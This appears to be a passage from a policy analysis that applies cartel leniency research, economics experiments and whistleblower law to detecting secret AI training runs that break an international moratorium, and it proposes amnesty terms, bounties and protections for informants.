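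The threat to report can even hold a conspiracy together. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2006), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, analyse one-off illegal exchanges such as bribes, in which one side pays first and the other may fail to deliver. Suppose a developer pays a smuggler in advance for chips, and the smuggler keeps the money. Without amnesty, the developer would be fined 100 for reporting, so the smuggler can ignore the threat. With amnesty, the developer pays nothing if it reports and faces an expected fine of 20 if it stays silent, so the smuggler has good reason to deliver. Once the chips arrive, silence is worth 10 to the developer, so it keeps quiet and the deal succeeds.

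This requires an amnesty generous enough to make the threat believable, but not so generous that the developer would report anyway. A reward above 10 would ruin the deal, because the smuggler would expect to be reported even after delivering. Letting the smuggler claim the same amnesty would also ruin it, because the smuggler could take the money and report first. An amnesty open only to AI developers could therefore give them more power over their suppliers.

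### Who could report a hidden AI project

The design of an amnesty for breaking an AI moratorium has to be inferred from cartel law and the models above. Idowu and colleagues adapt leniency to AI, but they study AI agents that collude with one another, and they suggest letting the first agent to report keep or even improve its payoff. That would be the wrong reward for a company with a secret model.

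The participants in a clandestine project would hold different pieces of evidence:

| Participant | What it could prove | What it should give up to get amnesty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What it trained and how | The model and any advantage from the methods |
| Cloud provider | How much computing power the project used, and when | Its profit from the contract |
| Chip supplier | How many chips it delivered, and where | Its profit from the sale |
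| Funder | Who paid, and what they expected in return | Its stake in the project |
| Manager | Who gave the orders, and what the work was for | Bonuses and shares tied to the project |

Existing leniency rules would fit this group badly because most of the participants are one another's suppliers and customers. According to the European Commission's *Leniency*, the Commission's programme covers secret agreements between competitors and excludes vertical restraints, which are restrictions agreed between firms at different stages of supply. An AI amnesty would have to cover anyone who knowingly helped.

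Silence is harder to maintain with more participants. If five parties face the payoffs of the two-member game and decide independently, each does better by staying silent only if it thinks the chance of any given partner reporting is at most about 4.5%, compared with 16.7% for two parties. For ten parties, the limit is about 2%. Real participants would not have equal stakes, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

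In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad made a similar point about firms that fix prices through shared software. A few executives may be able to keep an ordinary cartel secret, but engineers, data scientists, product managers and salespeople can all see parts of a software scheme. A secret training run would probably involve at least as many specialists, though each may know only a fragment of it. The cloud provider might be able to prove heavy use of chips without knowing what they were computing, and a provider that never asks has nothing to confess. A pause could require cloud companies to ask customers above a certain size what they are running.

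If knowledge of the conspiracy is scattered among its members, that is a reason to give later reporters some reward too, as Europe does. To keep members competing to report first, the amnesty could give the first reporter full immunity and later reporters a small reduction in their penalty, say 20%, only if their evidence fills a specific gap.

### Taking back the head start

A firm that leaves a cartel goes back to competing, and its past membership leaves its rivals no worse off, apart from the fines. But a developer that confessed after six months of secret work might own a better model than anyone else. If amnesty let it keep that model, it could plan to build in secret and confess just before inspectors arrived, so the amnesty would make cheating less risky.

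The developer should therefore have to surrender the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. It should also have to surrender earlier versions saved during training, and any smaller models or training data made with the secret model's help. It should not delete anything on its own, because the weights are evidence. A safer order would be to stop all training, let inspectors seal the systems, give the monitor one secured copy and then delete everything else. The monitor would destroy its copy once the case was over.

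An AI developer could still hide copies, as with any deletion order, but the American process partly addresses this risk. An applicant first gets a conditional letter, and normally gets a final one only after the investigation and any prosecutions are finished. If a hidden copy turned up, the developer should lose its immunity and face the original penalty plus one for lying.

After deleting the model, the developer would still know the methods used to build it. It should describe them fully to the monitor, including experiments that failed, because knowing what doesn't work also saves time. The monitor could then look for the same methods in the developer's later models. Sharing the methods with all the other parties would remove the developer's advantage, but it would also move everyone closer to the capabilities the pause was meant to delay. Confidential disclosure to the monitor seems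 better, although it would make the monitor an attractive target for spies. Any remaining advantage could count against the developer's future allowance of computing power.

Some other terms would need changing for AI:

- **Marker:** The applicant should have to stop training as soon as it gets one, and should lose its place within days if it fails to produce evidence. Otherwise a developer could use the marker to block other applicants while it finished its model.
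- **Timing:** A developer should get full immunity only if it reports before any alarm. Suppliers and staff should be able to report even after an inspection has begun, since an insider can quickly turn an ambiguous signal into proof.
- **Repeat use:** A company should get immunity once. The limit should also bind its affiliates, its successors and any new company under the same control, or a group could rotate through subsidiaries.

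Whether to exclude the organiser from amnesty is a more difficult question. Exclusion means the organiser can't plan a violation and then escape punishment by confessing, which matters most for the party that holds the model. However, Spagnolo points out that other firms may hesitate to report if they aren't sure whether they count as ringleaders, and that a ringleader who can get amnesty is one more person the others can't fully trust.

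In the two-member game, if B organised the conspiracy and can't get amnesty, B will never report. A can then safely stay silent, so excluding the organiser from amnesty makes the conspiracy more stable. The effect is smaller with five participants. If only the organiser is ineligible, the highest chance of any other given partner reporting that an eligible participant can tolerate rises from about 4.5% to about 6%.

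An AI amnesty should probably exclude the organiser, but define the term narrowly. Federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York similarly offer immunity to co-conspirators, but exclude an organisation's highest-ranking person and anyone with "primary control over the operations" (Ballard Spahr, 2026). Everyone below that level knows that the offer is open. An organiser that confessed and gave up the model could still receive a lower penalty, as firms that coerced others can in Europe.

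### When the project promises a decisive lead

The prospect of a decisive lead makes silence more valuable to anyone who would share in that lead. If a developer sees a 5% chance of a lead worth 1,000, the value of silence rises by 50, from 10 to 60. Even if the developer were eligible for amnesty, it would need a reward above 60 to make reporting the better choice whatever its partner did. Without a reward, it would do better to stay silent unless it put the chance of its partner reporting above about 55%. Amnesty alone would be a weak incentive for such a developer to report, even if the terms let it keep its model.

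The cloud provider and the chip supplier may not share the prize. If they receive only ordinary payments, silence is still worth 10 to them, and a reward of 11 for reporting could end the project. This suggests aiming the amnesty mainly at participants who are paid in cash, and making it easy for them to qualify, because they have no model to surrender.

The developer could respond by promising its partners a stake in the project. Suppose the authority offers a reward of 100 to the first reporter. To keep four partners silent, the developer would have to give each a stake worth at least another 90, or 360 in all, while the authority has to pay only one reporter. A 5% chance of a prize of 1,000 could not cover those stakes, but a 5% chance of 100,000 easily could. The partners should also doubt such promises, because they could hardly ask a court to enforce a share in an illegal project, and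 a developer with a decisive lead might no longer need them.

So amnesty can still work when the project promises a decisive lead, but only if at least one well-informed participant expects to gain too little from that lead to stay quiet. Some people will not decide based on what they stand to gain. An engineer might report the project without any reward because they fear losing control of the model, or refuse any reward because they believe the project will protect the country.

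A developer can also reduce the number of partners it has to trust. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so a hidden project there would need fewer outside companies than one at a developer that rents its computing power. The project would also need fewer engineers if AI systems did most of the research. Few companies would then be able to confess under an amnesty, and the chance of a confession would depend on the remaining employees.

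## What leniency did in experiments and in practice

Amnesty works largely by making conspirators distrust one another, but it is hard to tell from a model how strongly real people react. Economists have let students form cartels in the laboratory and compared the results under different rules. They have also searched the records of real cartels for changes after a country introduced leniency or improved its terms.

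### Student cartels

In a typical experiment, subjects play competing firms for real money. Before setting prices, they can agree to discuss them. Subjects who do so have formed a cartel and, under most of the rules tested, risk a fine.

In a pioneering experiment that Jose Apesteguia, Martin Dufwenberg and Reinhard Selten published in 2007, groups of three set a price only once. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) explain in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* that leniency led to fewer cartels than fines alone, and that a reward for reporting did not reduce them further, although theory predicted it would.

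Firms in a one-round game have no future cooperation to lose by reporting, so the game probably exaggerates the effect of leniency. Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), in *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, kept 156 students in Amsterdam in fixed groups of three for at least 20 rounds. Each student played a firm, and the firm with the lowest price in its group won the whole market. Where fines applied, a cartel had a 15% chance of being discovered each round, and if it was discovered, each member lost 10% of its revenue. Under leniency, the first member to report paid no fine and the second paid half.

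| Rules | Rounds with price talks | Rounds with a price above the competitive level | Cartels in which somebody undercut the agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking | – | 47% | – |
| Talking allowed | 47% | 60% | 72% |
| Talking, with fines | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Talking, with fines and leniency | 13% | 16% | 97% |

In the experiment, leniency halved the number of cartels and made the remaining ones nearly worthless to their members. Members reported 78% of them, and none lasted more than one round. Refusals also prevented cartels, because all three members had to agree before they could talk, and about 10% of the subjects under leniency never agreed. A developer planning a hidden project could get around a refusal by trying another cloud provider, but each provider that refused would then have information it could report.

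Bigoni and colleagues recruited 390 subjects in Stockholm and Rome and put them in pairs. Each subject earned 100 points a round under competition and 180 at the best cartel price. A subject who undercut that price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20. The fine was 200 points, and a cartel had a 10% chance of being discovered each round. Subjects could also secretly report the cartel when they cut their price, before the partner saw the cut, as real firms can.

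| | No enforcement | Fines | Fines and leniency | Fines, leniency and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a pair without a cartel formed one | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Share of rounds in which a pair had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Share of cartels that a member reported | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |

Fines alone reduced the number of cartels but raised average prices. In 29% of the cases where only the partner had cheated, the victim reported the cartel and paid the full fine just to punish the cheat. The threat of this seems to have deterred cheating in the other cartels. Leniency lowered average prices, though not below their level without enforcement. The reward, which gave a lone reporter the partner's whole fine, lowered prices to the competitive level.

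The reward worked much better here than in the 2007 experiment, perhaps because the subjects played for many rounds and could learn. It also led subjects to try to form cartels more often than under leniency alone (48% of the time, against 38%), mostly to betray their partner and collect the fine. These traps did little harm in the laboratory, but during a pause, somebody who lured a developer into an illegal training run to claim a reward might leave a dangerous model behind.

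Under fines alone, close to 40% of convicted cartels re-formed immediately, but pairs in which one member had cheated on the cartel and reported it almost never tried to collude again. Bigoni and colleagues also ran a first test of excluding the ringleader from leniency, as an AI amnesty might. The exclusion did not weaken deterrence, but prices rose. They treat the result as very preliminary because they had not designed the experiment to answer that question.

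### Fear of a partner or fear of an inspector

In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) tried to separate these two fears by having 256 students in Rome play the same game with different fines and chances of detection.

| Comparison under leniency | Change in the share of subjects who tried to form a cartel |
|---|---|
| Fine of 1,000 and no chance of detection, compared with no enforcement | Down nearly 50 percentage points |
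| Chance of detection raised from zero to 2%, fine still 1,000 | Down 2.9 points, not statistically significant |
| Fine cut from 1,000 to 200, chance of detection raised from 2% to 10% | Up 9.3 points |

The last change left the expected fine at 20, but subjects formed more cartels. Under leniency, they seem to have feared their partners more than the authority, and a large fine made betrayal more frightening. Without leniency, the chance of detection mattered much more.

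These results are not enough to conclude that a pause can do without inspectors. About half of the 50-point fall also occurred when the fine was the same but there was no detection or leniency, a case in which theory predicts no fall. The instructions may have deterred some subjects simply by telling them that cartels were illegal. Each of the eight sets of rules was also tested on only 32 students, in a single session.

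The cartels that did form also did very well when nobody was looking for them. With leniency and a fine of 1,000, the average price was 4.70 when there was no detection and 3.77 when there was a 2% chance of it. The competitive price was 3 and the best cartel price was 9. A 2% chance of detection is probably too small to explain the whole difference. Still, conspirators who trust one another are the greatest threat to a pause, and leniency alone does little to stop them.

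Most of these students could exchange only price proposals, whereas real conspirators can talk about anything. Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2020), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let subjects chat freely and found that leniency had little effect. Brisset and Peterlé (2025), in *Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence*, cite a second experiment with a similar result and suggest that free conversation builds trust. Leniency did deter subjects in the 2007 experiment, who could talk for ten minutes, but they met only once and so had no relationship to protect.

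The experiments with free conversation are probably the closest match to a secret project, where people would talk every day for months, and their results are the least encouraging. But those experiments used pairs of students, while a project with a hundred engineers would include many who hardly knew one another and would need all of them to keep quiet.

### Counting cartels that nobody has found

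Researchers who study real cartels can observe only the ones that are detected. If convictions rise after a reform, the authority may be catching a larger share of cartels, or more cartels may be forming.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, got around this problem by looking at how discoveries change over time. In a simplified example, 100 of 1,000 industries have a hidden cartel. Each year the authority discovers 18% of the cartels, and 2% of the other 900 industries form a new one. Eighteen cartels disappear and 18 form, so the total stays at 100 until a reform changes one of the rates.

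| Effect of the reform | Discoveries in the first year | Discoveries per year in the long run | Hidden cartels in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 100 |
| Detection rate doubles | 36 | 19 | 53 |
| Formation rate halves | 18 | 9 | 53 |
| Both | 36 | 10 | 27 |
| Formation rate doubles | 18 | 33 | 182 |

When detection improves, discoveries jump immediately because the authority can now find cartels that formed under the old rules. If discoveries later settle below their old level, fewer new cartels must be forming. Miller applied such a model to every criminal charge in American cartel cases over about 20 years, and his tests suggest that the 1993 reform improved both detection and deterrence. Penalties also rose at that time, which may explain part of the improvement. The laboratory results with fines alone showed that fewer cartels do not necessarily mean lower prices.

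The European evidence was weaker at first. Brenner (2009) found no significant change in how long cartels lasted after the European Commission introduced leniency in 1996. *The Cost of Uncertaincy*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, describes a newer EU-funded study of the 2002 switch to near-automatic immunity. The study covered 151 cartels that the Commission convicted between 1996 and 2021, and found that the average life of discovered cartels rose soon after the reform and fell later.

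A reform that works should produce this pattern. The least stable cartels collapse immediately, so the ones left to be discovered are unusually durable. Later, the authority catches even these sooner. Cartels that formed after the reform lasted 65% less time than earlier ones, but part of this gap may arise because the data end in 2021. A cartel that formed in 2010 and lasted 20 years could not have appeared in them.

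The American and European results favour automatic leniency terms over case-by-case discretion. An AI regulator should therefore publish in advance exactly what the first party to report a violation will get.

Evidence from profit margins does not depend on which cartels were discovered. *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (Dong, Massa and Zaldokas, 2019) examines countries that adopted leniency at different times between 1990 and 2012. Firms' gross margins fell after their country adopted it, which suggests that some hidden cartels broke up or became less effective.

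However, firms also merged more often. In *How Effective Were Leniency Programs Globally?*, Žaldokas notes that these mergers lowered the share prices of customer firms, presumably because investors expected those customers to pay more. Similarly, Heim, Hüschelrath and colleagues (2022) found in *The Anticompetitive Effect of Minority Share Acquisitions*, using data from 63 countries, that firms bought more minority stakes in domestic rivals immediately after a country introduced leniency, but only where the programme seemed effective.

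An AI developer could react the same way by buying its cloud provider or a stake in its chip supplier, so the authority enforcing a pause should watch for such deals.

### Why firms apply less often

In 2024 firms filed over a third fewer leniency applications than in 2015. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes yearly growth rates in *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends*. They cover many countries, including some outside the OECD, but exclude the United States. Chained together, with 2015 set at 100, they give roughly:

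| 2015 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 36 | 41 | 50 | 79 | 63 |

The 383 leniency applications in 2023 were the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025). Some of the earlier decline was a return from an unusual peak. The law firm Osborne Clarke says the car parts cartels led to many applications in the mid-2010s, often several for different tenders or technologies.

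The pandemic probably explains much of the low point in 2020. Authorities carried out 64% fewer dawn raids (surprise searches of company offices) that year, and leniency applications fell by 46%. This fits the theory that firms confess when they fear discovery, though other disruptions from the pandemic could also have reduced applications.

Applications might also have fallen because leniency worked, leaving fewer cartels to report. In the example above, discoveries do eventually fall if a reform deters new cartels. But applications more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, so a steady disappearance of cartels cannot fully explain the changes in applications.

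Another possible cause is private damages, the compensation that a cartel's victims can claim in court. Leniency protects a firm from fines but usually not from these claims. Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues recount that Lufthansa received full immunity for reporting the air cargo cartel, and that the German railway Deutsche Bahn then sued it for €1.76 billion. Cartel damages actions in the European Union have grown eightfold over the past decade, according to WilmerHale's *Private Enforcement of EU Competition Law* (2025).

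This explanation is plausible, but applications fell just as sharply in countries where such lawsuits had long been common, including the United States (Competition Policy International's *Does a Drop in Cartel Decisions Highlight Shifting Patterns of Engagement*). Chambers suggests that the lawsuits had a particular effect in Europe because they were new there and firms could not predict how they would develop. Private damages may also reduce applications for a better reason, by deterring firms from forming cartels.

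Brisset and Peterlé tested the effect of damages on 118 students who could chat freely. Without damages, pairs had a cartel in 27% of the first ten rounds. The share rose to 48% when each member had to pay its part of the damages, and to 59% when a member that reported could pass its part on to the partner that did not. It was 35% when a public fund, financed by fines, paid the reporter's part. Subjects reported less often when they faced damages.

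Surprisingly, a larger potential penalty led to more cartels. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that subjects expected their partners to lose more by reporting, and so trusted them more. Bodnar and colleagues had found the opposite effect on cartel formation when subjects could only exchange prices, and weaker effects when they could chat, so the effect of larger penalties is far from settled.

The British competition authority has proposed giving the first leniency applicant full immunity from damages, but the European Commission firmly opposes this (Jones Day, *No Blankets Allowed*, 2026). Economists writing for the World Economic Forum argued that the law can minimise the first applicant's liability and still let victims recover everything they lost (*How can EU antitrust enforcement against cartels be improved?*, 2015).

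If rivals could sue a developer for breaking a pause, its suppliers and staff might face claims too. An AI amnesty should therefore protect the first of them to report, and fines on the other participants could compensate anyone harmed.

Filing is also expensive. A company whose cartel sold in ten countries may have to confess in all of them, and being first in one does not guarantee being first in the others. A&O Shearman (2025), another law firm, blames these costs and risks, together with private lawsuits, for greatly reducing applications in many countries. The members of an international pause could avoid some of the costs and risks of filing by agreeing that one application to one office would secure the same place in the queue everywhere.

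Some authorities may also have relied too heavily on confessions. *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (OECD, 2023) gives one possible reason for the decline: the early success of leniency led authorities to spend less on finding cartels themselves, which gave firms less reason to confess. The European Commission has since opened more investigations on its own initiative.

The most recent signs are mixed but somewhat better. Authorities decided 26 leniency cases in 2025, up from 21 the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. Asian companies have started applying to the European Commission for leniency again after several years in which none did. But leniency applicants prompted only 11% of enforcement actions in 2025, while complaints prompted 32% and authorities began 25% on their own initiative,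 according to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026). These figures seem to include non-cartel offences, for which leniency is often unavailable, and the origin of 29% of the cases is unknown.

### How far the evidence reaches

Leniency has worked best when several participants can prove the offence, those who stay silent face large and fairly certain penalties, and the authority finds some cases without their help. A pause could create these conditions more easily for suppliers and employees than for a developer with a chance at a decisive lead. In the experiment with 390 subjects, cheating could earn a subject at most 324 points in a round, and nobody could win a prize that made them immune to fines.

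A good result for antitrust might also not be good enough for a pause. Leniency in that experiment cut the share of rounds with a cartel from 58% to 26%, which would be a major success in most industries, but a single hidden project could defeat a pause. Speed is also a problem, because the international cartels described earlier lasted 8.1 years on average, and cutting that by 65% would still leave nearly three years. In the worked examples for a pause, the others had between 4 and 13 months to respond.

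A new AI regulator would also have no record of catching anyone. Even the American programme drew few applications in its first 15 years, although the country had been prosecuting cartels since the nineteenth century. The regulator could build a reputation by finding and punishing small violations, such as undeclared chips or false records, before it faced a secret frontier model.

The regulator of an AI moratorium would have great difficulty learning whether its amnesty worked. Miller could study two decades of cartel cases across the American economy, but a pause with six members might produce no confessions for years. The regulator could not tell from that alone whether everyone was complying or a project was well hidden, so it would need inspections.

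## Rewards and protection for individual whistleblowers

A company that breaks a pause may decide never to confess, but its employees can still report it. The company compares what the secret project could earn with the likely penalty. An engineer on the project gets only a small part of the gain and may think the work is dangerous. A regulator can exploit this difference by protecting and paying people who report.

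### What it costs to keep staff quiet

Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, modeled how rewards for individual whistleblowers affect a cartel. Each firm in the model needs n employees who end up holding proof of the conspiracy. If the authority offers a bounty B for that proof, the firm has to match it for each of these employees, just as the developer in the earlier example had to buy the silence of all its partners. Silence costs the firm n × B, even if the authority would pay only the first person to report.

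This example uses the earlier payoffs of 10 a month for colluding, 16 for cheating and 4 for competing, with a monthly discount factor of 0.95. If the authority has a 5% chance of auditing the industry each month and the fine is 60, expected fines are 3 a month, which reduces the value of colluding to 7. A firm that cheated and reported the cartel, paying no fine, would gain 9 at once (16 − 7) but lose 3 in every later month (7 − 4), a loss worth 57 today. To make the firm report, the authority would have to pay it 57 − 9 = 48.

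Now suppose that each firm has 20 informed employees who expect to stay permanently. The firm can keep them quiet by paying each a monthly bonus equal to 5% of the bounty. If a firm that reports also gets amnesty, a bounty of just over 48/20 = 2.4 is enough to break the cartel. Each firm would then have to pay just over 2.4 in bonuses every month out of the 3 it gains from colluding, and the firm would do better to cheat and confess.

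This result requires amnesty for firms. Without it, a firm that cheated on its partner would still have to pay its staff to keep quiet, so the bounty would reduce the cartel's profits without making it less stable. This is a good reason for a pause to offer both amnesty and bounties.

The model assumes that the authority can protect people who report. If it can't, the effective bounty is the reward minus the whistleblower's losses from retaliation. The model also assumes that firms openly bribe their staff, which AI developers would hardly need to do. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Engineers at a company like this would already share in whatever a secret project earned, and a reward for reporting has to compete with that.

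Aubert and colleagues also expect firms to adapt. A firm cannot use future bonuses to keep a departing employee quiet, so it has to match the whole bounty at once. Firms will therefore keep informed staff longer than they otherwise would, and tell fewer people about the collusion even if the work suffers. In a secret AI project, both responses would serve the pause by slowing research.

### How many people can keep a secret

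If each insider in a project independently has a 2% chance of reporting in any given year, the chance that at least one of 100 insiders reports that year is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. With 20 insiders, the chance is about 33%.

| Insiders | Chance of a report within 4 months | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 13% | 33% | 70% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% | 26% |

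The 2% is a guess, and nobody has measured the true figure for an AI company. The comparison between rows matters more. In the earlier examples, the other members of a pause had 4 to 13 months to respond to a violation. A project with 100 witnesses would quite likely leak in that time, but one with five probably would not.

AI is reducing the number of potential witnesses. If models write the code, run the experiments and read the results, a project that once needed 100 researchers might need 20, and eventually five. A reward could make up for part of this. If it doubled each person's yearly chance of reporting from 2% to 4%, the yearly chance of a leak from a group of 20 would rise from 33% to 56%, but the chance from a group of five would be only 18%. A pause that relies on insiders is therefore likely to work better in its early years than later, unless it requires a minimum number of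 people to know what large computing clusters are doing.

The assumption of independence is also shaky, because people on the same project share a manager and a worldview, and a developer planning a violation would surely pick its most loyal staff. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody on the team would ever report, and a 50% chance that each member would report with a probability of 4% a year. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a leak from 100 people falls from 87% to 49%, and adding more people can never raise it above 50%.

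Insiders may also leave reporting to someone else. If each of 100 insiders expects a colleague to report, and their individual chance of reporting therefore falls to 0.5% a year, the project has a 39% chance of leaking within a year, only slightly higher than for a group of 20 at the original rate. Paying only the first reporter helps, because anyone who waits for a colleague to report risks losing the reward. Not every employee is a potential witness, since a technician who replaces broken chips, for example, may not know what the others are training.

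### What rewards have done in practice

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), the best-known study of who exposes corporate fraud, examined the 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, did not find most of them. A 2007 draft of the paper credited employees with 19% of the discoveries, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. No group accounted for more than 20%.

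Employees are well placed to notice fraud, so 19% seems low. A likely reason is that they usually suffer for reporting it. Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception was employees who could sue under the False Claims Act. This American law lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Employees exposed 38% of the frauds where the law applied, compared with 18% where it didn't.

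This is encouraging, but the Act applies mostly in industries that sell to the government, such as health care and defence, which may differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. The study also includes only detected frauds. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee on whether such laws prevent fraud. Lee studied companies subject to state versions of the Act, which offer the same kind of reward, and found that these laws can help deter fraud.

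The SEC has its own programme, which pays 10–30% of penalties above $1 million. By late 2024 it had paid informants over $2 billion, including $279 million to a single person. A regulator can therefore keep a promise to reward informants on a large scale, but we can't tell from these sums alone how many of the cases the SEC would have found anyway.

Antitrust authorities started offering rewards later and have mostly paid less. South Korea has paid cartel informants since the 2000s, and for years it capped the payment at 3 billion won, roughly $2 million. Britain raised its maximum from £100,000 to £250,000 in 2023, which might still be too little to persuade an executive who expects never to work in the industry again.

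The US Department of Justice started paying for tips about antitrust crimes only in July 2025. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Department of Justice Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*, the crime must harm the revenue or property of the Postal Service. The condition exists because the Postal Service has the legal power to pay informants, and the department's antitrust division uses that power under an agreement.

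The department announced its first award on 29 January 2026. An informant received $1 million for helping to expose bid rigging at EBLOCK, an online auction for used cars, which agreed to a fine of $3.28 million (Foley's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award*). The postal condition was easy to meet because the conspirators had sent documents through the mail (Baker McKenzie 2026). Baker McKenzie also expects the award to intensify the race between companies seeking leniency and employees seeking a reward. Aubert and colleagues recommended combining leniency with rewards in this way.

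A senior official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports in the programme's first eight months, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). That is promising but gives little indication of how many of the reports are any good. The clearer lesson for an AI regulator is that, without its own legal authority and money to pay informants, it might have to rely on another agency's and reward only reports connected to that agency, as the DOJ does with the Postal Service.

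### False reports, delay and bypassed managers

Critics worry that rewards attract false accusations. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for reporting fraud against the government did not increase frivolous suits, but this may not hold for a pause, which would be newer and have less familiar rules. Aubert and colleagues suggest penalizing reports that turn out to be unfounded, and the same reasoning works for individuals.

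Suppose the reward is 100, rejected reports are penalized, and the authority wrongly believes 20% of false reports and wrongly rejects 20% of true ones. A liar expects 0.2 × 100 minus 0.8 times the penalty, so any penalty above 25 makes lying unprofitable. An honest reporter expects 0.8 × 100 minus 0.2 times the penalty, and so gains on average as long as the penalty is below 400. Some penalty will deter liars without deterring honest reporters as long as the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

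However, people dislike risking a penalty for doing the right thing, and an engineer who has seen only part of a project can't be sure what it is. A pause should penalise only people who knowingly make false reports, even if honest errors lead to a few needless inspections.

Rewards also give insiders a reason to wait. If the fine grows with the size of the violation and the reward is a share of the fine, an early report earns less. Suppose an insider could claim $10 million today and $11 million next month. Waiting pays unless there is at least a 9% chance that somebody else reports first or inspectors find the project. If there are 20 insiders and each reports at a rate of 2% a year, the chance that one of the others reports within the month is only about 3%.

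A month's delay in reporting fraud costs money, but the same delay in reporting a breach of the pause could give the violator a decisive lead. The reward should therefore shrink the longer an insider waits to report. If it started at $10 million when the insider first had good evidence and fell by 5% each month, nobody would gain by waiting. The SEC can already reduce an award when a whistleblower delays unreasonably.

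Companies object that rewards lead staff to bypass their managers. They are partly right, because many breaches of a computing cap would be mistakes that a company could correct in a day if somebody told it. The SEC lets an employee report internally first and treats the date of that report as the date they reported to the SEC, provided they go to the SEC within 120 days. In a pause, 120 days could be all the time available, so a week would be more sensible. Employees should always be free to go straight to the regulator, because if the chief executive ordered the violation, an internal report only warns the people who are hiding it.

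### Retaliation and how to hide the informant

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper also describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which the executive denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues thinking of speaking up can tell who is right.

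The law can compensate whistleblowers after the fact, but it would be better if the company never learned who had reported it. Confidentiality alone may not ensure this, because the authority's actions can reveal the informant. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019).

Suppose only one engineer outside the inner circle knows about a hidden training run. If inspectors come only after somebody reports, their arrival proves that the engineer talked. The company can therefore threaten to ruin the engineer's career if inspectors ever appear. If the threat works, the company never has to carry it out and so loses nothing by making it.

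Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the authority's response less revealing. Suppose inspectors always visit after a report but also visit in 30% of months without one. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that the engineer would report in a given month, a visit raises its estimate to 27% instead of 100%. To keep its threat credible, the company would have to punish the engineer after routine visits too, which is expensive and gives a loyal engineer a reason to report. Reporting also adds less to the engineer's risk, because the inspectors might have come anyway.

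In their model, the authority may also have to respond less strongly to reports. Ignoring many good reports would be too risky during a pause, so inspectors should rely on frequent routine visits instead. They would also have to avoid walking straight to the one rack of chips that mattered, or the company would guess that someone had told them where to look.

This work implies that a regulator shouldn't be reassured when a company's staff report nothing, because the company may be honest or may have frightened them into silence.

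### What AI staff can use in late 2026

AI employees in the United States and Europe have more protection than when Kokotajlo left OpenAI, but hardly anyone would pay them for reporting.

| Measure | Status | Protects staff | Pays a reward | Would cover a breach of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, mainly those who manage safety risks | No | If the developer put the pause in its published safety framework |
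| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No longer | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed in Congress | Yes, employees and contractors | No | If the pause were federal law, or the breach posed a serious danger |
| EU AI Office channel | Open | Through general EU law | No | Only if it also broke the EU's AI Act |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Passed by the Senate | Yes | 10–30% of the fine | Only if it involved illegally exported chips |

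California's SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can fix the problem (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

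The special protections apply only to staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). A pretraining engineer who notices an undeclared run might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a violation of the act.

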